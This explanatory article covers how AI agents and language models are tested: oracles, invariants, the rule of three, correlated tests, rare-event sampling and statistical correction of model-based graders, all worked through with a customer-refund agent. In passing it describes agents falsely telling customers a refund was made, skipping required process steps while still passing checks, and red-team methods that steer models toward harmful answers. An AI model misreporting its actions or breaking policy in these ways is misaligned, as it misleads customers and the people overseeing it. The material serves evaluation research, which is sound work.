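# Invariants, production traces, generated tests and model-based graders: the evidence on how to assure AI behaviour

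## How AI behaviour is tested and what counts as a correct result

Testing an AI system means giving it an input and deciding whether what it does in response is acceptable. Many of the systems companies now deploy are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or *agents*, which are language models that also use software tools to take actions such as looking up an order or sending a payment. A team that deploys one often has to show that it behaves acceptably. To do so, the team needs *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that the system's rate of unacceptable behaviour in use is below a stated level.

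A team can test an AI system by writing a few strict rules that it must never break, replaying real usage, checking results against an outside record, generating thousands of tests, or having another model grade the outputs. These methods differ a good deal in how much human work they take and how far their results should be trusted. The evidence on these differences comes from statistical theory, experiments, comparisons with human judges, expert audits, studies of real conversations and incident reports.

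### Inputs and oracles

A test needs an input and a *test oracle*, meaning whatever decides whether the output is acceptable. William Howden first used the term in software engineering in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the usual reference for the vocabulary. It defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what testers did to a system and how the system responded, and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable", though for some records it may return nothing. The survey measures real oracles against a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that is always right. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is truly acceptable and *complete* if it accepts everything that truly is, but in general no oracle is both.

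For some programs it is easy to find a good oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The calendar rule shows that 1900 was not a leap year, so the function's answer for 1900 can be checked against it. The *oracle problem* is that for most programs nobody has the right answer ready, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work.

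Language models make it harder to decide what counts as a correct result, because one request can have many acceptable answers and a small change in wording can change the response. The same request can also produce different responses on different runs. According to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, details of hardware and implementation can cause this even when engineers set the model to pick its most probable next word every time. Failures can be rare and subtle, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reckons that real confidence often takes tests on millions of inputs, which produce far more outputs than a team can pay people to label as good or bad. The labellers may also disagree about what a correct answer looks like.

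### One agent, many kinds of test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that can issue refunds for an invented shop. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy. The agent has 15 software tools, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. If that is the whole request, the agent should look up the order, check the policy and refund the money.

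An *invariant* is a condition that must hold for every input or run. For this agent, the obvious invariant is that no refund exceeds the amount paid. A refund of $540.40 for the bottle breaks this rule, and a tester can see that without knowing the correct refund. An invariant is only a partial oracle, however, because an agent that refuses every customer a refund would never break the rule.

A *metamorphic relation* is an invariant over two or more related runs. For example, "My bottle leaks, I want my money back" and "I'd like to return the water bottle because it's leaking" should lead to the same refund, provided the tester resets the order database in between. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, this relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂), where x₁ is the original request, x₂ is the paraphrase and f is the refund that the agent pays. An agent that wrongly refuses both customers also satisfies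 it. Terragni favours such relations mainly because a tester can write one once and use it to check any number of automatically generated pairs. But a paraphrase sometimes shifts the meaning, so some violations are false alarms, and a person has to read them to find out which.

A *property-based test* checks an invariant on many automatically generated inputs. For example, a program might generate ten thousand orders with odd discounts, split payments and partial returns, let the agent handle each one, and check every refund against the payment. Barr and colleagues explain why invariants work well with generated inputs when they discuss fuzzing, which feeds a program random input until it crashes. A rule like "never crash" usually holds for all inputs, so any input can test it, whereas most specifications tie particular inputs to particular outputs.

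A *generated test* is any test for which a program or a model wrote the input, the expected result or both. A model asked for difficult cases might describe a customer who returns opened headphones after 40 days, and add that the agent should refuse. The input is useful whoever wrote it, but the expected result may be wrong. If the shop allows 60 days for headphones, the test penalises an agent that correctly accepts the return.

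A *production trace* is the record of messages, tool calls and results from a real use of the system. It is more realistic than a test with an invented customer, but it isn't labelled as correct or incorrect. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, lists the lack of ground truth for grading as one of the weaknesses of production monitoring.

Someone or something therefore has to read the trace. A *model-based grader*, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores another system's output. Anthropic's post sketches checks for a refund agent. A model decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and finished within ten turns. A *human label* is a person's verdict on an output, and teams use human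 labels as the reference for checking a grader.

Finally, an *independent oracle* is one whose errors come from a different source than those of the system under test. The shop's payments database is an example, because it will show that no money has moved even if the agent writes "I have refunded your $54.04". A human expert who knows the refund policy is also an independent oracle, but an expensive one.

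### How far a database check goes

Yao and colleagues grade their agents by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with a target state that people specified in advance, and by checking that the agent gave the customer any figures the task called for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database comparison as deterministic ground truth with unambiguous success criteria. The comparison is deterministic, but the criteria are less clear than that suggests. The database records that $54.04 was paid out, but a person had to decide beforehand whether it should be, and people write ambiguous rules. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of τ-bench in which small ambiguities in the policy, the database target or the wording of the success criteria could change the verdict. Anthropic reports that in the benchmark's successor, its model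 Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking rules along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, such as banking and insurance, and graded the result separately from the process. In one task, an agent has to file a dispute over a bank transaction and also give the customer a notice that regulations require. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69% reached the right final state, but only 14% also met every process requirement. A database check alone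 would therefore have accepted 69% of the runs, although about four in five of those broke at least one requirement.

That figure relies on a model-based grader, which judged the requirements that plain code could not check. A single failed item failed the whole run, so a strict grader would inflate the figure. But even if half of those process failures were the grader's mistakes, two in five of the accepted runs would still be faulty, which is a lot for an oracle that looks so reliable.

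### Where inputs come from and what judges the output

The common names for testing methods tend to run two choices together. "Replaying production traces" fixes the source of the inputs and leaves the judge open. "LLM judge" does the reverse. Teams can combine them freely, as the refund agent shows:

| Source of inputs | Judged by an invariant | Judged by a model-based grader | Judged by an independent oracle |
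|---|---|---|---|
| Production traces | Check last month's refunds against the amounts paid | Have a model score last month's conversations against the policy | Have a refunds specialist decide a sample of last month's cases afresh |
| Cases written by hand | Check the refund limit in each case | Have a model score tone and explanation | Compare the final database with a target that a person wrote |
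| Generated inputs | Run a property-based test | Have a model score conversations with simulated customers | Have a specialist label a sample of the simulated conversations |

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025), a taxonomy of test design, likewise treats inputs and oracles as separate matters.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict, such as asking a model, from the authority that justifies it. That authority is whatever one would cite to defend the verdict, which might be a written policy, a person's criteria or only what the model absorbed in training. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as oracles, nearly all for ordinary software. In 35 the authority was a written description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it was the existing code or its tests, which means that a bug already in the code counts as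 correct, and in another 17 it was the model's own knowledge. By this reasoning, a model's verdict on a refund is better justified when the model checks the refund policy than when it answers whether the refund "seems right". Mughal and Bilal state that this ranking is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates.

Software engineers have long tested programs against what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by a different team or in a different programming language. They treat disagreement between the versions as a sign of a fault. The method is less useful the less independent the two versions are. If the refund agent and its grader work from the same mistaken summary of the returns policy, they will agree on the wrong refund.

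### Finding faults and estimating how often they occur

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two aims of testing. Debug testing looks for defects so that someone can remove them. Operational testing runs the program on the mix of inputs it will receive in use to learn how reliable it is. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares them to driving practice and the driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving.

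A long list of bugs found and fixed is poor evidence about the failure rate, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

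Zhao writes the probability of failure on a random request as

p = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible requests x. P(x) is the share of real requests that are x, a distribution known as the *operational profile*. O is 1 if the response f(x) is a failure and 0 if it is not. (For an agent that answers differently from run to run, one can read O as the chance of failure on x.) Both choices from the table are in this formula: the inputs supply P and the oracle supplies O, and an error in either spoils the estimate. It also follows that p belongs to an agent in a particular setting. If an agent botches every gift-card refund, it fails on one return in ten in a shop where a tenth of returns involve gift cards, and the fault never shows in a shop that does not sell them.

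Machine-generated inputs usually follow a different distribution from real use, as Barr and colleagues note, and this can make them good at exposing certain faults. To estimate a failure rate from them, a team has to reweight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in practice. Looking for faults is still as important as estimating the failure rate. In their mathematical models, Frankl and colleagues found some cases where testing to find faults left the program more reliable than testing on realistic inputs, and others where the reverse was true. They counted every failure as equally bad, but the shop would want to find a fault that pays out $50,000 once a decade, even though it barely changes the failure rate.

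### Checking the oracle and counting the work

Oracles make mistakes, so a team needs to know how often. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that an oracle flags, and *specificity* is the share of good outputs that it passes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refund conversations are bad. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 40 of the 50 bad conversations and 19 of the 950 good ones. The team has 59 flagged conversations to read, about a third of which are good, and the grader misses ten bad ones. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a sound oracle has 100% sensitivity and a complete one has 100% specificity.

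*Mutation testing* checks tests without waiting for real faults. Engineers plant small faults in a program, such as changing a 30-day return window to 300 days, and count how many the tests detect. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers judge an oracle more often by its resemblance to a known oracle than by whether it catches planted faults.

All of this takes people's time, which Barr and colleagues divide into writing oracles and evaluating outcomes. For AI systems, it helps to count the time spent writing rules, labelling outputs, reviewing alarms and maintaining tests.

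Rules that look simple can take a lot of work to write. For CXBench, Yu and colleagues turned regulations into 53 rule cards, and three senior software engineers reviewed how each one was translated into a check. Another expert annotated 120 recorded conversations to help refine the model-based grader. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite their customers' instructions repeatedly until each task had only one correct outcome. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never solved, in case the task was faulty. Artificial inputs take longer to review because a person has to make sense of an odd scenario before judging the response. Tests also go out of date as the product and the model change, so Anthropic recommends giving them a clear owner.

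Advice on how to spend this effort differs, even within one company. An older Anthropic guide for developers recommends putting volume above quality, because it considers many automatically graded questions better than a few graded by hand. The 2026 post suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It argues that a small sample is enough early in development because changes at that stage tend to have large effects. It also warns against trusting any score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

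## How much a number of passed tests can show

If the refund agent handles 300 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. An agent that fails on average once in 500 conversations has a 55% chance of passing all 300.

### The rule of three

Let p again be the agent's failure rate on random requests from real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising coincidence. By the usual convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

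(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 300 tests the bound is 1%, and for 30,000 tests it is 0.01%. If a person needs two minutes to judge each conversation, judging 300 takes ten hours and judging 30,000 takes 1,000 hours.

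A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for 300 tests is a rise from 1% to 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the team needs new tests to bring the bound back to 1%, because it has now fitted the agent to the original 300.

The error bars that most evaluations report are uninformative when a system passes every test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula, √(p(1 − p)/n) with the observed rate as p, then gives zero, so twenty passed tests would seem to prove that the system never fails. The error bars are also too short in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software can compute.

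Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule of three to eight public test suites for AI safety. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the harm rate. Clean results are useful evidence about common harms, because a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing a suite of 520. But a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts would pass all 2,100 about 81% of the time.

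All of this assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the distribution of real use, and that the oracle misses nothing.

### Tests that resemble each other

Teams often make tests from templates, such as "a customer wants to return [item] after [number] days", and let a program fill in the blanks. An agent that handles one variant correctly will tend to handle the others too, so the hundredth variant adds little. Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation r. It is 0 if tests from the same template are no more alike in their results than any other tests, and 1 if they always give the same result. For n tests in groups of m, the *effective sample size* is

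n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The denominator is the *design effect*, a term from survey research. If 10,000 tests are made from 100 templates and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, which leaves 10,000/50.5, or about 198, effective tests. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1.5%. A team that treated all 10,000 tests as independent would have reported 0.03%. Adding variants hardly helps, since even a million tests from these templates would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent tests. Writing another hundred templates would double the effective number.

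Using 198 in the rule of three is an approximation. Kaur explains that the design effect describes how much an average score varies, not how likely a record with no failures is. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. For the same 100 templates and the same r, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. A cautious team can avoid choosing r by counting templates. If 100 representative templates produced no failure, then at most about 3% of such templates would produce one, and the failure rate can't be higher than that.

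When every test passes, the team also can't estimate r from the results, because identical results don't show whether tests from the same template behave more alike than tests from different templates. The team has to estimate r from earlier versions of the system or from other models.

Measured correlations vary a lot. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for maintaining industrial equipment. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, for a design effect of about 40, so the questions were worth roughly 130 independent ones, little more than one per rule. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of 0.74 between variants of school maths problems, but only about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project.

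Ignoring the correlation can make a score look much more precise than it is. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. For the coding tasks, public results from three earlier systems were nearly enough to predict this loss of precision. Predicting it for the maths problems required a separate pilot with at least 15 source questions, which used more model calls than one full evaluation. Both studies measured correlation in tasks that models often get wrong, and it could be quite different for rare failures.

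The same formula applies when a team asks one model-based grader for repeated verdicts, so the gain from repetition is limited. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item gave less information than two independent ratings would have.

### Tests that differ from real use

Suppose 2% of customers write in a language that none of the tests use. The tests give no evidence about these customers, and the agent might fail all of them. After 300 clean tests, the overall failure rate could be about 3%, which is this 2% plus the 1% from the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, it could still be about 2%. Kaur points out that, in general, clean results on one distribution place no upper bound on failures under another unless the team can justify an assumption that links the two.

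Kaur also compared two well-known safety test sets with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity, measured by shared vocabulary, was 0.18 between prompts within the test sets and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

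Small differences in wording can also matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Replaying production traces lets a team test with its customers' own wording, though a sample of past conversations contains few rare wordings.

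Test results are also harder to interpret when testers start an agent partway through a long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous task with four stages, where the agent fails all ten test attempts at each stage. Based on these 40 results, the agent could make up to 169 attempts in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, the limit is ten attempts. Both figures assume that each stage is no easier in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

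### Failures that the oracle misses

If a fraction p of conversations fail and the oracle detects a fraction s of those failures, it flags a random conversation with probability p · s, ignoring false alarms. If it flags none of n tests, the upper bound on p · s is 3/n, so the upper bound on p is 3/(n · s). With 80% sensitivity, 300 clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for an oracle that detects every failure.

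Some oracles catch a much smaller share of faults. In CXBench, a check of the final database would have caught only about 36% of the faulty runs. With such a check, 300 clean results would give an upper bound of 2.8% on the rate of faulty runs.

This correction only works if the team knows the check's sensitivity to the failures its own agent makes. A check on refund size has zero sensitivity to wrongly refused refunds, so even 30,000 clean results put no limit on how often those happen. Measuring sensitivity requires bad outputs that people have labelled, which are hard to collect when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 50,000 ordinary conversations to find 50 bad ones.

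False alarms don't make the bound too low, but at 98% specificity they would give people about 600 good conversations to review in 30,000.

### Invariants need as many tests as anything else

Checking an invariant on n inputs shows only that it held for those inputs. If no refund in 30,000 test conversations exceeds the amount paid, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.01% on the rate of excessive refunds, under the same assumptions as before. But a program can check the invariant, so nobody has to read all 30,000 conversations.

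A team can avoid this limit by proving the invariant or enforcing it. A proof covers every possible input, but while it is realistic for a short piece of payment code, it is much harder for a language model. To enforce the invariant at run time, the payment system rejects any refund larger than the payment, whatever the agent requests. This prevents excessive refunds if the check is correct and every refund passes through it.

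Enforcement does not change the agent's error rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, separates the chance that a component fails from the chance that its failure causes harm, and containment changes only the chance of harm. The agent may still try to refund $540.40 for a $54.04 bottle and tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Reaching rarer failures

A team that suspects where the failures are can test there more heavily. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides requests into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose 1% of returns are for purchases split across several payment cards, and engineers suspect these cause most wrong refunds. A random sample of 3,000 returns would include about 30 split payments. If the team instead runs 1,500 tests on split payments and 1,500 on everything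 else, it is far more likely to find the fault.

If all 3,000 tests pass, however, the overall bound is worse than the 0.1% a random sample would have given. Ordinary returns make up 99% of use, and their bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. Stratifying lowers the overall bound only when the team knows how common each group is and already has good evidence that the lightly tested groups are safe.

*Importance sampling* changes the probabilities more directly. Testers draw outputs from a *proposal*, a version of the system that fails more often. To correct for this, they count each failure x as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the output's probability under the original system and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal fails on one response in ten, and each failing response is 1,000 times less likely under the original system. Then 500 samples will contain about 50 failures,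 each counting 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in 500 tries.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often five small open models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. They sampled from altered versions of the models, made by adding a vector to each model's internal activations that pushed it towards unsafe answers, and corrected for the change. One model, Olmo-3-7B, gave a harmful answer to only 0.3% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

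To do this, the team needed the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and a model-based grader to recognise harm. Its estimates also apply to particular requests, so estimating a failure rate in real use would still require knowing how often customers make each request.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the probability of much rarer events. Their *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports efficiency gains of more than 800 times over plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The method needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a score that shows when the model is getting closer to it. The gains were measured on small models and simple events, such as whether particular words appear. For GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

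If a proposal never reaches the failures that matter, the estimate is too low, perhaps zero, and looks the same as an estimate for a system that rarely fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events.

Forecasting is an alternative when a team can't construct a proposal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful output in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which is more informative than recording a pass or fail. They fitted a line to the ten highest-risk queries on a transformed scale and extended it to larger numbers of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The models dated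 from 2024, and most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful text. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so a team can't use the method to forecast outcomes for customers its tests leave out.

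## Correcting a model-based grader with human labels

Suppose a model-based grader scores 10,000 of the refund agent's conversations, and 1% of them, or 100, break the refund policy. The grader has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90 of the bad conversations. It has 95% specificity, so it also flags 5% of the 9,900 good ones, or 495. In total it flags 585 conversations, or 5.85%, and only about 15% of those flags are right. A team that reported the flagged rate as the failure rate would overstate it almost sixfold.

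A team that knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can undo this. If p is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity),

because flags come from bad conversations that the grader catches and good ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the rate but doesn't identify which flags are right, so someone still has to read all 585 flagged conversations to find the 90 bad ones.

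### Uncertainty about the grader's own errors

In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, outputs that both people and the grader have judged. When failures are rare, small errors in these estimates greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the team believes that specificity is 95% when it is really 94%, the grader flags 6.84% of conversations and the formula gives a failure rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If specificity is really 96%, the formula gives a negative rate.

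Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes this uncertainty. Write f for the flagged rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The variance of the corrected estimate is then roughly

[ f(1 − f)/N + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²,

where N is the number of outputs that the grader scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more.

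Suppose people label 1,000 random conversations, about 10 of them bad, and the grader scores so many others that the first term is negligible. The corrected estimate is then 1% plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the grader's specificity, because 99% of conversations are good and each could trigger a false alarm. Counting the bad conversations among the same 1,000, without the grader, gives 1% plus or minus 0.6 points. At two minutes per label, the team would spend 33 hours on calibration and get a less precise estimate than from the labels alone.

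Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader beats human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the failure rate must be between about 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 1%, both would have to be about 99%. They also tested seven current models as graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a grader helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

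With this correction, the calibration set doesn't need a realistic share of bad outputs, so a team can collect bad conversations on purpose, for example from customer complaints, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. This works only if the grader detects those conversations as reliably as other bad ones, and conversations that led to complaints may well be easier to detect.

### Reusing a calibration set on another model

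Calibrating a grader once and applying the same correction to every new version of an agent can make comparisons between versions less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example in which two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying one shared correction to both models widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero, making the wrong conclusion look more certain.

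The graders were much better at telling right from wrong answers when the answers came from Qwen. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the outputs under test. Calibrating separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide.

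Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ. A difference is a useful warning sign, but finding none doesn't make a shared correction safe. In mathematics there was no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction gave estimated gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points between two models whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. A team that changes its refund agent every month should therefore expect to need some new human labels every month.

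### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the grader. If the labelled conversations are a random sample, they are also direct evidence about the failure rate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both purposes. For the refund agent it could work like this:

1. The grader scores 100,000 conversations and flags 5.85% of them.
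2. People label another 1,000 random conversations and find 11 bad ones, or 1.1%.
3. The grader scores the same 1,000 and flags 65, or 6.5%. The sample has 0.65 points more flags than usual, so it probably also has slightly too many bad conversations.
4. The team lowers the human figure by some fraction λ of the 0.65 points.

As a formula,

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample).

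In the original version λ is 1, which gives 1.1 − 0.65 = 0.45%. That adjustment is too large here because most flags are false alarms. The best λ is the covariance between the human and grader verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts, about 0.15 in this example. Each extra flag then counts as 0.15 of a bad conversation, and the estimate becomes 1.0%.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because a random sample has, on average, the same flagged rate as the whole. With the best λ, it is also never less precise than the human labels alone (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). A useless grader gets a λ of zero. In practice the team has to estimate λ from its labels, which adds some noise when there are few of them. The labelled conversations must also come from the same distribution as the rest. A calibration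 set padded with complaints would bias this method, though the Rogan-Gladen correction can still work with such a set.

### How many labels a grader saves

If the grader scores far more outputs than people label, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times what the human labels alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between human and grader scores. The share of labels saved is therefore about ρ². A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, so 640 labels with the grader give about the same precision as 1,000 without it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes judging automatic graders by this share instead of by how closely they match people. Because the correlation is squared, even a grader that tends to prefer what people dislike can save labels.

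For a grader that only passes or flags, ρ² can be calculated from the grader's sensitivity and specificity and the failure rate. The table shows some values of ρ² at 90% sensitivity.

| Failure rate | Specificity | Share of flags that are right | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 42% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 56% |

The grader in the running example agrees with people on 95% of conversations, but it saves only 130 labels out of 1,000, or a little over four hours of work out of 33. Studies of graders often report agreement, which is a poor measure of savings when failures are rare. A grader that passed every conversation would agree with people 99% of the time and save no labels.

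When a team compares two versions of an agent on the same requests, the relevant correlation is between how much better people rate version A than version B on each request and how much better the grader rates it. Suppose a grader gives both versions high marks for simple returns and low marks for disputes. Its scores may correlate well with people's, but if they don't reflect which version handled a particular dispute better, the grader doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed for the comparison.

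Gao and colleagues tested this on six machine-translation datasets in which people had scored every output. They repeatedly hid all but 20 to 200 of the human scores and tried to recover the true difference between each pair of systems. When they used only GEMBA, a grader based on a language model, the 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores through prediction-powered inference raised this to about 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. With very few labels, however, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives, so they suggest a permutation test instead. Giving the two systems separate texts rather than the same ones raised the variance of human-only comparisons by between 16% and 181%, depending on the dataset.

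### Why a grader often can't do better than halve the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on these savings. If the grader agrees with people no more often than the evaluated system produces a good output, then ρ² is at most 1/2, so the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores. The theorem assumes that all verdicts are pass or fail, that the grader agrees with people at least 50% of the time, that people label a random sample, and that the final estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts.

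They describe this as the situation at the frontier, where a new model is better than any model available to judge it. But the condition compares two error rates, so it can also hold for a grader far more capable than the system it judges. The refund agent fails in 1% of conversations, so the limit applies to any grader that misjudges at least 1% of them, and the grader in the example misjudges about 5%. As the agent becomes more reliable, it gets harder to find a grader accurate enough to avoid the limit, which is a problem for a team trying to show that failures are rare.

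Dorner and colleagues' proof has two parts. They first show that no unbiased estimate can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. They use the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. They write down the probability of each combination of human and grader verdicts, calculate how much information the data contain about the failure rate, and find that the bound equals the variance prediction-powered inference achieves. The saving therefore can't exceed ρ².

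It remains to find the largest possible ρ² for a grader that meets the condition. They express ρ² in terms of the agreement rate, the system's success rate and the grader's sensitivity, and maximise over each in turn. The most useful grader turns out to be one that catches every bad output and makes only false alarms. If its agreement rate and the system's success rate are both a, then

ρ² = (2a − 1)/(2a),

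which approaches 1/2 as a approaches 1. For the refund agent, this grader would flag all 100 bad conversations and another 100 good ones. Half of its flags would be right, and it would save 49.5% of the labels.

The measured savings in human labels were usually smaller than the limit. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier to grade answers to multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot responses. The number of labels needed fell by less than half in every case except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Letting the grader report probabilities instead of firm verdicts increased the savings slightly, but they stayed below half when the grader was weaker than the model it judged.

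### Giving the grader an advantage

The limit is higher if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes ε times as many, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. The grader in the third row of the table misjudges 0.2% of conversations, a fifth of the agent's failure rate, so the theoretical limit is a factor of ten, but the actual reduction is about a factor of five.

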